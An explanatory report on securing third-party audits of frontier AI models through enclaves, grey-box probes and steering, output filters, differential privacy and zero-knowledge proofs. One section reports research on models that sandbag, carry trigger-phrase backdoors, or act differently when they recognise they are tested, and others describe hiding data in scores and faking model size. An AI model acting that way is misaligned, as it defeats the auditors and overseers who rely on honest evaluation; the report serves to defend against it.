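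This reply is convincing for a company protecting a benchmark. If a developer stole MLCommons' reserved prompts, MLCommons would have to pay for new ones and might have to withdraw some scores, which would be a serious but recoverable loss. The developer would have to sabotage a server, involve several employees and risk a scandal, all for a better result on one test. Those risks matter much more than the $159 price of the parts. The company can also combine the enclave with a contract that forbids tampering and lets the auditor inspect the machine. The main danger is overconfidence, since an auditor who believes the enclave is unbreakable may send it material, such as the laboratory's 100 prompts, that it would never have sent under a contract alone.

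The reply is much weaker for rival states. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the training of powerful models, and each relied on attestations from the other's data centres. Each government could order its technicians to open the machines, and no court could make it pay damages. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so China would also have to trust that no US agency had obtained their keys. Gloria Z points out that whoever controls those keys can produce a valid attestation for any software without having the chip, and thinks that depending on vendors from a single country is probably unacceptable.

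Even an unbreakable enclave would leave a large gap, because its attestation doesn't cover the rest of the data centre. Gloria Z gives the example of 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the operator hid 1% of that capacity, it would have 10¹⁷ operations a second for a secret training run. The run would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty that MIRI has proposed, in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

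The two states would therefore have to compare attestations with other evidence. Gloria Z suggests monitoring electricity use and network traffic, issuing surprise challenges to check what is in a GPU's memory, and repeating randomly chosen computations. Using several vendors' hardware would also be more valuable here than in a commercial audit. If an American and a Chinese chip both attested to the same result, a forger would have to defeat hardware from two rival countries. But neither state would want to load its most capable model into a chip made by the other's companies, so this would work best for computations that involve few secrets.

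Gloria Z's long-term solution is open hardware, meaning chips whose designs anyone can inspect. Several projects already publish designs for security chips. Commercial demand for private AI services should help fix many of the flaws that matter to a benchmark's owner. It is less likely to produce chips that could withstand a government that has the machine in its own building because, as Gloria Z acknowledges, companies gain little from protecting their products against such extreme adversaries.

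## Examining a model's internals and limiting what leaves

The biology test measures what a model does when someone asks it for help, but not what it could do if it were no longer trained to refuse or did not recognise that it was being tested. To study that, an auditor needs grey-box access, meaning access to some of the model's internal signals without a copy of its weights. Those signals contain far more information than a score, so the parties also need strict rules about what may leave the enclave. Similar rules are useful in audits without access to a model's internals.

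### What questions and answers can miss

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, gives three examples of problems that outside questioning cannot reliably detect:

- Suppressed capabilities: the model has an ability that it does not show in the test, perhaps because it deliberately underperforms.
- Covert mechanisms: someone may have trained the model to behave differently when a prompt contains a secret phrase. An auditor who does not know the phrase is very unlikely to include it among 1,000 prompts.
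- Hazardous knowledge that the developer has not fully removed: the model may fail every question about a pathogen although the knowledge is still in its weights, where a little more training could bring it back.

Some of the best evidence concerns models that recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI's o3. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and sometimes speculates in that reasoning that it is being tested. When researchers deleted this speculation, o3's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, and when they inserted it, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An auditor who can only send prompts and read answers could not have run this experiment, because it required editing the model's reasoning.

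Auditors who read a model's reasoning will miss any suspicion of being tested that the model leaves out. Anthropic examined the internal signals of its Mythos Preview model and found unstated signs of test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. Another Anthropic method, which translates internal signals into sentences, found unstated signs 16% of the time. These figures depend heavily on the detection method, since a detector could be reacting to artificial wording. Apollo Research, which tests models for the leading developers, could also benefit from the access it recommends. The o3 result is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the model's reasoning and saw its behaviour change.

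Many audits don't need internal signals. The central claim in the biology test was about the version on sale with its usual safeguards, so the model's answers are the right evidence. But if the developer claimed to have removed dangerous biological knowledge from the model, its answers would be weak evidence, because a model that refuses to help can get the same score as one that lacks the knowledge.

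### Activations, steering and gradients

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. For each token, a layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them with its weights and passes a new list to the next layer. These intermediate numbers, called activations, change from one prompt to the next, while the weights stay the same.

An auditor can look for hidden knowledge with a probe, a small program trained to recognise a pattern in the model's activations. The auditor gives the model true and false statements about a pathogen and trains the probe to tell the two sets of activations apart. If the probe also works on new statements, the model probably distinguishes true from false on this subject, even if it refuses to discuss the subject. A failed probe is weaker evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, because the knowledge might be in a layer or form the auditor did not check.

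Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. In *Dialz*, Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke describe steering vectors, which strengthen or weaken a concept such as honesty. One way to make a vector is to average the activations for prompts that involve the concept and subtract the average for prompts that do not. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic used steering to weaken the signals linked to test awareness in two of its models, and that some kinds of misbehaviour then increased.

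A gradient measures how much a model's output would change if each input changed slightly. For example, a model that computes 2x₁ + 3x₂ has the gradient (2, 3), because raising x₁ by 1 raises the output by 2, and raising x₂ by 1 raises it by 3. An auditor could use gradients to find out which words in a prompt led to a refusal, or to search for wording that avoids the refusal.

The tiny model also shows why developers worry about this kind of access. Its gradient is its weights, and its activations can reveal the weights with slightly more work. Someone who saw that the inputs (1, 2) gave 8 and that (2, 1) gave 7 could solve w₁ + 2w₂ = 8 and 2w₁ + w₂ = 7 to get the weights, 2 and 3. The calculation is much harder for real models, which have many layers and steps that are not simple multiplication. But an auditor who could record unlimited exact activations might be able to reconstruct parts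 of the model.

### Instruments inside the enclave

A well-designed enclave prevents outsiders from copying its memory, which also blocks the ordinary tools for studying a model's internals. The parties therefore have to build such tools into the software they both approve.

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argued that auditors need to understand a model's internals to uncover latent risks. Tlaie's think tank, Pour Demain, has since designed a system for this. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, it lets the auditor record activations, steer the model, calculate gradients for its inputs and see which "experts" (sections of the model that handle only some tokens) it uses. GLM-5.1, for example, uses about 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters at a time (vLLM, *GLM-5.1*). If questions about a pathogen activate the same experts whether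 or not the model refuses to answer, the model may still contain some of the knowledge.

The ICML paper describes a similar system with three parts: an enclave, a standard interface that provides useful signals without revealing the weights, and a filter that limits how much anyone can extract. In an audit of whether the developer has removed dangerous biology, a request might go like this:

1. The auditor submits 500 true and 500 false statements and asks the system to train a probe on one layer's activations.
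2. The interface checks that the agreement permits this instrument on this layer.
3. The model processes the statements, and the probe trains on the activations inside the enclave. The system holds back some statements to test it.
4. The filter checks that the result is a single accuracy figure, rounded to a whole percentage, and that the auditor has not used up the agreed number of requests.
5. The system releases the figure, logs the request and deletes the activations.

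A standard interface would let auditors write a test once and use it on several developers' models. Pour Demain's design has no instrument for fine-tuning (training the model a little further), which Apollo Research lists among the minimum that auditors need. This is a significant omission when auditing whether knowledge has been removed from a model, because the most direct check is to fine-tune the model briefly and see whether the knowledge comes back.

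The ICML paper also describes three ways to host the system, which distribute trust differently so that more developers might accept one of them. A neutral host is still safest, because anyone who can open the machine may be able to attack the enclave and bypass the filter.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* calls the underlying enclave technology ready for production, which is optimistic given the attacks of 2025 and 2026. It is more cautious about the interface, which someone still has to build and test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a wider gap between design and implementation. Researchers agree that secure infrastructure can allow deeper access, but developers and auditors have not implemented all that is possible.

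### The GLM-5.1 test

Pour Demain tried some of these instruments on GLM-5.1, running in an enclave with eight H200 GPUs. It used *vLLM-Lens*, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that can read and steer activations in very large models. Researchers found signs of test awareness in other large models that they did not find in smaller ones, so an auditor cannot safely substitute a smaller model.

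McCann-Sayles and Verma say that the enclave slowed GLM-5.1 by 33% to 38% with the instruments attached, but their detailed results show a slowdown of 33.4% for that model, compared with 6.7% without the instruments. The 38% figure and the timings below seem to come from a second model that they do not name.

| How the model ran | Without an enclave | In an enclave | Slowdown from the enclave | Slowdown for GLM-5.1 |
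|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| In the slow mode that the instruments need | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| In the slow mode, with the instruments | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The instruments are small programs that copy out the activations as each layer runs. They take little time themselves, and most of the slowdown comes from having to send the GPU its instructions one at a time. A GPU needs hundreds of instructions from the main processor to produce one token. To save time, the software normally records the whole sequence once and replays it with a single instruction per token. A replay skips the instruments, so the software has to turn the recording off. The extra messages slow the model disproportionately in an enclave, which encrypts the traffic between the two processors.

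The percentages don't include the slowdown from the slow mode itself. Without an enclave, that mode took more than three times as long as normal running. Using the instruments inside an enclave took almost five times as long as normal running without one (2.168 seconds compared with 0.445).

The slow mode probably matters less when the GPU handles many prompts together. In another trial, *vLLM-Lens* processed 1,000 prompts in batches on a much smaller model and was only about 20% slower than normal. The tool also ran three lie-detection probes on 371 samples with GLM-5, the predecessor of GLM-5.1, in under six minutes on a group of H100 GPUs. If an enclave added a third to that, the auditor would wait about two minutes longer. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest using the slow mode only for the layers under study, which should reduce the slowdown further.

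The test shows that speed is not a serious obstacle, but it is weaker evidence about security. GLM-5.1's weights are public, so no developer's secrets were at risk. Pour Demain also demonstrated its access controls, but McCann-Sayles and Verma do not report any attempt to extract weights despite them. In its standard form, *vLLM-Lens* works only with activations passed between layers, so the timings do not show how much time computing gradients would add.

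### Deciding what may leave

Every audit needs rules for releasing its results, whether or not it uses an enclave. The right rules depend on whose secrets the results could reveal.

| Audit | What could be released | Main protection | What the audit report loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret prompts on a secret model | Total and topic scores; a few answers for the auditor | Fixed format and size | The reasons for most failures |
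| A model's internals | Accuracy of a probe; effect of steering on a score | Analysis inside the enclave | Raw activations that others could re-examine |
| Training data | Counts of matching documents; a small sample | The developer's review | Proof that most of the matches are relevant |
| Usage logs | Rates for large groups of conversations | Differential privacy | Rare kinds of misuse |
| Tests at several hospitals | A score and number of patients for each hospital | A minimum number of patients | Details of the patients whose scans the model got wrong |
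| Incidents across an industry | One total per period | Secure aggregation | Which company had the incidents |

The parties should agree on these rules before the test runs, so that the developer cannot block an embarrassing score afterwards. If the filter withholds anything, the audit report should include the rule that the filter applied.

### Adding noise to a score

Under differential privacy, one record can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, or about 2.72 at ε = 1. The usual way to achieve this for a score is to add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero and makes large values rare. The chance of drawing noise near x is proportional to e^(−|x|/b), where b is the scale. If one record can change the true score by at most Δ, the parties set

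b = Δ/ε.

This works because moving the true score by Δ changes the likelihood of any published value by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b), which equals e^ε.

In a test with 1,000 prompts, replacing one prompt changes the pass rate by at most 1/1,000. At ε = 1, the noise therefore has a scale of 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points. With 50 prompts, one prompt can change the rate by 1/50, so the scale is 0.02, or 2 percentage points. The noise stays within about three times the scale 95% of the time. The last column below gives the margin of error the test would have even without this noise if the true rate were 30%.

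| Prompts | Scale of the noise | 95% range of the noise | 95% margin without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | ±0.3 points | ±2.8 points |
| 200 | 0.005 | ±1.5 points | ±6.4 points |
| 50 | 0.02 | ±6 points | ±12.7 points |
| 10 | 0.1 | ±30 points | ±28 points |

With 1,000 prompts, the noise is negligible compared with the uncertainty from the limited number of prompts. With 50, it makes an already imprecise score somewhat less precise, and with ten it makes the score useless.

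This protection does little for the biology test. The noise makes it hard to tell whether the model failed on a particular prompt, but the total would not reveal the wording of the prompts even without noise. The noise also does not protect the weights, because replacing the model could change all 1,000 answers. The method is more useful for usage logs and medical records, where each record is about a person.

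When one person can contribute several conversations, the protected record should be the person rather than the conversation. Suppose an auditor measures how often a chatbot helps with cyberattacks in a log of 10,000 conversations, with up to 20 from each customer. Replacing one conversation changes the rate by at most 0.0001, but replacing all of one customer's conversations can change it by 0.002. To protect each customer at ε = 1, the auditor needs to add noise with a scale of 0.002. With a scale of 0.0001, the guarantee for a customer with 20 conversations would be only ε = 20.

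### Repeated queries and small groups

Each new result about the same records weakens the privacy guarantee. In the basic calculation, the values of ε add up, so 20 scores at ε = 1 have a combined ε of 20. One record could then change the probability of the whole set of results by a factor of up to about 485 million, which is hardly a guarantee. To keep the total at 1, the parties could give each score an ε of 0.05. The noise on a 1,000-prompt score would then have a scale of 0.02, as large as the noise on a single 50-prompt score at ε = 1.

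Without a budget, someone could remove the noise by asking the same question repeatedly. If the system added fresh noise each time, the average of 100 answers would typically be within about 0.00014 of the true rate. The possible rates in a 1,000-prompt test are 0.001 apart, so the exact rate would be easy to identify. The system can save its first answer and repeat it, but this fails if the person rewords the question slightly. The total budget therefore has to cover all questions, as it did in the Dailymotion study.

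Results for separate groups of prompts use less of the privacy budget. If the 1,000 biology prompts are split into five topics of 200, replacing a prompt with another on the same topic affects only that topic's score. The parties can therefore publish all five scores at a combined ε of 1, each with noise of scale 0.005. They can also average the five noisy scores to get an overall score without using any more of the budget.

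Small groups are harder to deal with. If a topic has only ten prompts, the parties could merge it with a related topic or leave it out. If they leave it out but publish exact scores for the other topics and the total, anyone can calculate the missing score by subtraction. If an auditor suspects that a chatbot is dangerous only in one rare situation, merging may hide that danger. It would be better to write more prompts about that situation before the test than to try to get a usable score from ten prompts afterwards.

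### Why a size cap protects weights better than prompts

A filter can also limit how much data leaves the enclave, whatever the data contains. With a cap of 1 megabyte a day, a model with 70 gigabytes of weights would take about 190 years to leave. But a test with 1,000 prompts of 2,000 characters each takes up only 2 megabytes and could leave in two days.

The cap works for weights because there are so many of them. Storing each weight less precisely might halve the file size, but copying the file out would still take about 95 years. The cap is less effective for other things the developer wants to hide. A description of the model's architecture might fit on one page, and a rival could train its own model on the answers without copying any weights.

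To protect the prompts, the parties should set a separate, much tighter cap on what goes to the developer. The auditor already has the prompts, so sending it a large file of answers does not put them at risk. The developer needs only the total and five topic scores, which together can carry about 48 bits. A 2,000-character prompt is 16,000 bits, so a malicious program that hid part of it in the scores on each run would need more than 300 runs to leak the whole prompt. The specification allows one run per model version.

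This cap has to cover everything the developer receives. A 1-megabyte error log could contain half of the test, and a malicious program could also hide information in how long it takes to answer. Even an ordinary score can hide a message if it has too many digits. A decimal with 15 arbitrary digits carries about 50 bits, five times as many as a total out of 1,000. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway device for AI data centres that would process outgoing data so that it leaves no room for such messages. In a small audit, the parties could get some of the same protection by rounding every score, using a fixed format and releasing the results at a fixed time.

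A cap also determines how an auditor can study a model's internals. Suppose a model has 80 layers, and each layer outputs 6,000 two-byte numbers per token. The activations for one token would fill 960,000 bytes, almost the entire daily allowance. The auditor would have to analyse the activations inside the enclave and take out only the conclusions. That protects the weights well, but it makes exploratory research much harder, because the auditor has to know what to look for before seeing the data.

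### When the auditor cannot read the failures

Suppose the biology test counts 300 of the model's 1,000 answers as usable help, but the auditor is not allowed to read any of the answers. The auditor cannot tell whether the scoring program counted vague textbook chemistry as real help, whether most of the 300 failures have the same cause, or whether three of them are far more dangerous than the rest. The developer would also have little idea what to fix.

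The specification lets the auditor read 50 answers chosen at random, which is enough to catch a badly flawed scoring program but not a slightly flawed one. If 10% of the program's decisions are wrong, the sample has only a 0.5% chance of containing no errors. If 1% are wrong, the chance is about 60%. A random sample would also include only about 15 of the answers that the program counted as usable help. The auditor could learn more by having the enclave choose 25 of those and 25 of the others.

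A developer may refuse to release any answers from a version of its model that lacks safeguards, because some could be dangerous. The auditor could instead read them in a clean room, which Brundage and colleagues define as an isolated environment for analysing sensitive information. The auditor could still remember some of what they read, but would be unlikely to memorise hundreds of technical answers.

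Alternatively, a second language model could read the failures. *Auditor in a box* proposes replacing a human intermediary with a language model that both parties trust, running inside a secure environment. In the biology test, this model could sort each failure into one of eight agreed categories, such as "scoring error" or "detailed laboratory instructions". For 300 failures, this would release at most 900 bits. But the reading model will make mistakes, and the audited model's answers might contain text that misleads it. The auditor should first test the reading model on harmless examples whose correct categories are known.

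Some questions require evaluators to work inside the company, because an enclave that holds only the finished model gives no access to the developer's internal systems or the model's training history. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six staff from METR have started working at Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most outside evaluations have not included access to a developer's live internal systems, which makes it difficult to judge the developer's own safeguards. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) calls for outsiders to examine earlier versions of the model, the rewards used to train it and the developer's response to warning signs.

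Embedded auditors can follow up a strange result, ask an engineer about it and read the relevant records. A filter with a fixed list of permitted outputs doesn't allow any of this. But the developer has to trust embedded auditors with its secrets, and the auditors would find it harder to keep their prompts secret if they ran them on the developer's ordinary systems. An audit organisation could combine the two methods by running its secret prompts in an enclave at a neutral site, then sending embedded staff to investigate the topics with the worst scores, using new prompts that don't need to stay secret.

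## Proving or computing results without trusted hardware

An auditor who distrusts the machine's owner or the chip maker can use cryptography instead of an enclave. Zero-knowledge proofs can show which model produced an answer, while homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation can hide the auditor's question from the developer.

Zero-knowledge proofs are now feasible for large models. In November, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves answers from a model with 400 billion parameters on a single GPU. In February, Pal, Zahran and colleagues had still described such proofs as infeasible for large models in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026). Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation remain better suited to much smaller jobs.

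### From weights to a proof

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives an example of what a zero-knowledge proof hides. A program reads two secret numbers, 2 and 3, and publishes their sum. Anyone can verify from the proof that the program ran correctly and produced 5, but nobody can tell from it whether the inputs were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. In an audit, the secret inputs are the model's weights and the published output is its answer.

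The process has five steps:

1. The developer calculates a commitment to the weights and publishes it before seeing the test.
2. The developer runs the model on a prompt and saves the intermediate numbers.
3. Software turns the run into equations that those numbers must satisfy. Most of them describe multiplications and additions. For other operations, such as turning scores into probabilities, the software uses a table of correct outputs and requires each input and output to appear there as a pair.
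4. The developer proves that the equations hold by answering random challenges about them. It mixes random numbers into its answers so that they do not reveal the weights.
5. The auditor's computer checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the model's answer. It does not need the weights.

The developer must not be able to predict the challenges, so the software calculates them by hashing everything the developer has sent so far. Changing an earlier message therefore changes the challenges that follow. Hashing also lets anyone check the proof later without having taken part.

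Some proof systems need a trusted setup, in which someone generates secret numbers and must then destroy them, because anyone who kept a copy could forge proofs. FlashProve avoids this setup by relying on hash functions. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) also avoids it in a version of the DeepSeek model, with proofs that stay the same size however much computation they cover. An auditor should ask who carried out any setup, because a developer that did it alone could fake every result.

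### One check by hand

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the weights W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the activations X have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The developer reports that the product Y = WX has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

The auditor could repeat the multiplication, but there is a quicker way to check it. The auditor picks two random numbers, say 3 and 5, and uses them to combine the columns of each matrix:

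- X gives 3 × 5 + 5 × 6 = 45 and 3 × 7 + 5 × 8 = 61.
- Multiplying W by those two numbers gives 1 × 45 + 2 × 61 = 167 and 3 × 45 + 4 × 61 = 379.
- Y gives 3 × 19 + 5 × 22 = 167 and 3 × 43 + 5 × 50 = 379.

The last two lines match, as they should. If the developer had reported 51 instead of 50, Y would have given 384 and the check would have failed. A false second row of (48, 47) would have passed, since 3 × 48 + 5 × 47 is also 379, but the developer could have found that row only by knowing the random numbers in advance. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime p and each random number can take any of p values, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/p, or about one in two billion for a prime near 2³¹.

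The check saves more multiplications as the matrices get larger. Multiplying two 5,000-by-5,000 matrices the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications, while the check takes 75 million.

In this simple version the auditor has to see W. A real proof can avoid this with the sumcheck protocol, which uses several rounds to reduce a claim about a sum of many products to a claim about one number calculated from the weights. The auditor checks that number against the commitment.

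Checking a commitment to a model's weights uses the same geometry as secret sharing. Two weights, 5 and 3, define the line y = 5 + 3x. The developer lists 100 points on the line and commits to the list. Different weights would define a different line, which shares at most one point with the original, so checking one random point would expose a change in weights at least 99% of the time. With n weights the line becomes a curve, and two different curves of this kind agree at fewer than n points. If the list has 2n points, each random check exposes a change at least half the time, and thirty checks would all miss it less than once in a billion times.

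### What a proof costs

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, compares proof systems by their time per parameter per token, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second). For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the comparison counts only the parameters in use. FlashProve's test model, Llama 4 Maverick, uses about 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token.

| System | Model | Tokens proved | Time on one GPU | Picoseconds per parameter and token | Hides the weights? |
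|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama-2-13B | 2,048 | 803 s | 30.2 | Yes |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick | 24 requests of 1,024 | 223 s | 0.56 | Yes |
| Sable, November 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 0.69 | No |

By this measure, proofs became about 54 times faster in two years, partly because of newer GPUs. The improvement is larger for Maverick itself. The only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second, more than 5,000 times as fast.

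Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, attributes the system's speed to three design choices. FlashProve does most of its work on the parameters in use, proves many requests together after the model has answered them, and loads the weights onto the GPU a few layers at a time. When it proves one request at a time, its speed drops from 111 tokens a second to 17.

Proofs have become larger as proving has become faster. A zkLLM proof is about 200 kilobytes, a FlashProve proof about 19 megabytes, and the Sable proof in the table about 141 megabytes. An auditor with an ordinary computer can easily handle these sizes, though they are a nuisance for someone checking a chatbot on a phone.

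Proving is still much slower than running the model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 71 to 93 times the time an ordinary system takes to process the same prompt. This comparison leaves out the time the model takes to write its answer, which can be longer. On Solberg's GPU, a standard system read 4,096 tokens in 0.46 seconds and took about 0.6 seconds to write 15 more. Sable's figure also depends on the comparison. It is 41 to 50 times the running time of Solberg's own software, but about 90 times that of the faster standard system.

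Small models are easier to prove results for. Solberg reports that the system in Qu, Sun and colleagues' *zkGPT* proves a run of GPT-2 in about 22 seconds without a GPU. GPT-2 was the stand-in model in OpenMined's 2024 rehearsal. The start-up Attestable announced $20 million in funding in August 2026 and said it had made zero-knowledge proofs practical, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. Attestable calls its benchmarks alpha results and limits each proof to a window of about 16,000 tokens.

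### A test with 1,000 questions

Suppose an auditor wants proofs for 1,000 questions on a model with 70 billion parameters, all of which it uses for every token. Each question and its answer take up 500 tokens. The proving time is

70 billion × 500,000 tokens × 0.56 picoseconds = 19,600 seconds,

or about 5.4 hours on one GPU at FlashProve's rate. At zkLLM's rate of 30.2 picoseconds, it would take about 12 days. Solberg quotes a rental price of $2.50 an hour for a different GPU. At that price, FlashProve's 5.4 hours would cost about $14, which is trivial next to the $300,000 or more that Brundage and colleagues expect even a limited audit to cost.

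The estimate assumes that proving time rises in proportion to the number of parameters and tokens, and that the GPU can still handle full batches. FlashProve's developers measured its speed on requests of 1,024 tokens. If the software treated every 500-token question as a full-length request, the job would take about 11 hours. The proving time may also differ considerably for a model that, unlike Maverick, uses all its weights for each token. In Solberg's tests, a model that used only a tenth of its weights took several times as long to prove per parameter in use.

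The estimate also leaves out preparation and checking. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve needs about 39 minutes to commit to Maverick's weights. The developer has to do this only once for about 16 million requests. If each proof were as large as one of Maverick's, the auditor would receive about 19 gigabytes in total. Checking one proof takes about 21 seconds on a single processor thread, so a machine that could check 24 at once would finish in about 15 minutes.

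By these figures, a proof is fast enough for a test of this size. Running an enclave takes less computation, but protection against a forged attestation is worth several extra hours. A 70-fold overhead on every answer would be impractical for a service that answers millions of people. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) nevertheless describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

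Another way to save time is to prove the computation of only some layers. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) does this for models from GPT-2 to Llama-2-70B, though it reports only one run of the largest. If a developer altered 40 of a model's 80 layers, a proof of eight randomly chosen layers would miss all the alterations about 0.3% of the time. If the developer altered only one layer, the proof would miss the change 90% of the time. Sampling is therefore good at detecting that a cheaper model has been substituted, but bad at detecting a small edit. Song notes that the prototype also does not hide the weights.

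### What the auditor still has to check

FlashProve and Sable prove the output of a copy of the model that uses whole numbers. The version sold to customers usually uses floating point, which rounds fractions at each step, so its results can change slightly with the order of the calculations. Solberg reports that FlashProve's copy of Maverick chose a different next token from the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If these differences occurred independently, the two versions would write the same 100-token answer less than once in a thousand times.

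The scores may still be close. Solberg's copies of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, a gap smaller than the biology test's 2.8-point margin of error. But the knowledge and mathematics tests don't measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests. As with a model moved to a different chip, the auditor should first compare the two versions on prompts that are not secret, including ordinary refusal tests.

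By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the single most likely token after the text. That is enough for a multiple-choice test with one-letter answers but not for the biology test, where the danger lies in the details of a long reply. An optional setting checks every token against a looser standard. Neither setting checks the random sampling that varies a model's answers, or detects that the developer cut a reply short. Sable checks all of this, but Solberg warns that about 19,000 of its proofs would reveal the weights, so it currently suits only models whose weights are already public.

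The proof software may also contain mistakes. FlashProve's team wrote machine-checked proofs of the method's security and a slow reference program for checking results. Pogorelec reports that this program agreed with the faster one on every test, but that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, formal proofs and working code all describe the same system. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents the work as progress towards provable answers, and an auditor should treat it as a prototype.

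The developer would still see all the prompts, including the government laboratory's 100. The parties could avoid this by running the model and generating the proofs inside an enclave. Someone who broke the enclave might steal the prompts but could not forge a score for the committed model. This makes the combination better than either method alone for a high-stakes test. The hardware is not a large obstacle, since FlashProve needs only one H100 and about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory.

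### Hollow models

A valid proof can mislead about a model's size. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, describe how a company could declare a large model while running a small one. The proof shows that some committed weights, arranged in the declared architecture, produce the answer, but not that all of those weights contribute to it.

The simplest version of the trick is to add layers that do nothing. Each layer of a language model calculates a change and adds it to its input. If the weights that produce the change are all zero, the layer passes its input on untouched. A company could take a model with 20 layers, insert 60 empty ones and declare a model with 80. It would run only the 20 real layers to answer customers. The answers would be the same as those from the full 80, so every proof would be valid.

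Gong and colleagues also show how to make layers look wider than they are by arranging the weights so that only a small part of each layer carries the signal. Neither method requires training or changes the answers. The company would still have to prove the full-sized model, but if auditors asked for proofs of only a few answers, it would save money on the others.

This matters most when a rule or a price depends on a model's size. It matters less in the biology test, because a hollow model gives usable help exactly as often as the small model inside it, and the score is correct for whichever model the developer committed to. In that test, the auditor has more reason to worry that the developer will sell a different model from the one it committed to, which a proof of the test answers would not reveal.

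Gong and colleagues suggest that behavioural tests, comparisons with reference models and data on how the system runs might expose exaggerated sizes, but they did not test these checks. The best choice depends on what the auditor can see:

- If the weights are public, the auditor can calculate the commitment from the published file. In Sable, anyone can do this. Gong and colleagues' attack does not cover models with public weights.
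- If the weights are secret, the auditor can examine them in an enclave or clean room. Software can remove one layer at a time and measure how much the answers change. It should also calculate the commitment from the same file, so that the developer cannot show one model to the auditor and prove another.
- If the auditor cannot examine the weights, it can measure the model's speed and electricity use. A supposed 80-layer model that uses as much computing time as a 20-layer one needs an explanation, although efficient software may be a legitimate one.
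- Comparing the model's test scores with those of models of known size is the weakest check, because a good small model can do better than a bad large one.

Removing layers would quickly expose the 60 empty ones. It might not catch a subtler design in which every layer makes a tiny, useless change, so the auditor should also measure how much each layer contributes.

### Proofs of training

A proof of training would show that a particular set of weights came from an agreed procedure and dataset. It could make hollow models harder to pass off, and it could support claims about how much computing power a developer used. But the proof would have to cover an enormous calculation, because each update requires running the model and then calculating how to change every weight.

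*Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*, a University of Waterloo paper, reports that proving one update takes one minute for a network with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving 100,000 updates would take about 69 days. A model with 70 billion parameters is 7,000 times as large as that network.

Even if someone reduced the overhead to FlashProve's 70-fold, proving a training run that cost $50 million would cost about $3.5 billion. A proof would have to add no more than a few per cent to the cost to be practical for frontier training. Research groups are working to extend proofs to training, but a regulator cannot yet rely on a proof to verify a frontier run.

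*ZKPROV* (2025) describes a narrower method, for proving that a model was trained on an authorised dataset without revealing the dataset's contents or the model's weights. This could support a developer's claim to have used data with dangerous biology removed, though someone would still have to check the dataset before authorising it.

### Calculating on encrypted numbers

A toy version of homomorphic encryption shows how a developer can process prompts it cannot read. The auditor's secret key is 1,001. To encrypt a digit, the auditor adds a random multiple of 1,001 and some noise, which is a small random multiple of 10. To decrypt a number, the auditor takes the remainder after dividing by 1,001 and keeps its last digit.

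| | Calculation | Encrypted number | Remainder | Last digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt 2 | 7 × 1,001 + 10 + 2 | 7,019 | 12 | 2 |
| Encrypt 3 | 5 × 1,001 + 20 + 3 | 5,028 | 23 | 3 |
| Add them | 7,019 + 5,028 | 12,047 | 35 | 5 |
| Multiply them | 7,019 × 5,028 | 35,291,532 | 276 | 6 |

The developer can add and multiply without the key, and the auditor gets the right answers, 5 and 6. But multiplying makes the remainder much larger. If the developer multiplies the last result by 5,028 again, the remainder should be 276 × 23 = 6,348, which is more than the key. It wraps round to 342, so the auditor reads 2 instead of the correct digit, 8 (from 6 × 3 = 18).

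Real systems use far larger numbers and much stronger encryption, but noise limits them in the same way. To continue past the limit, a system has to refresh the encrypted numbers, which takes a lot of computation. A language model has dozens of layers with several multiplications in each, so it may need many refreshes. It also uses operations other than addition and multiplication, which the developer has to approximate or handle with special techniques.

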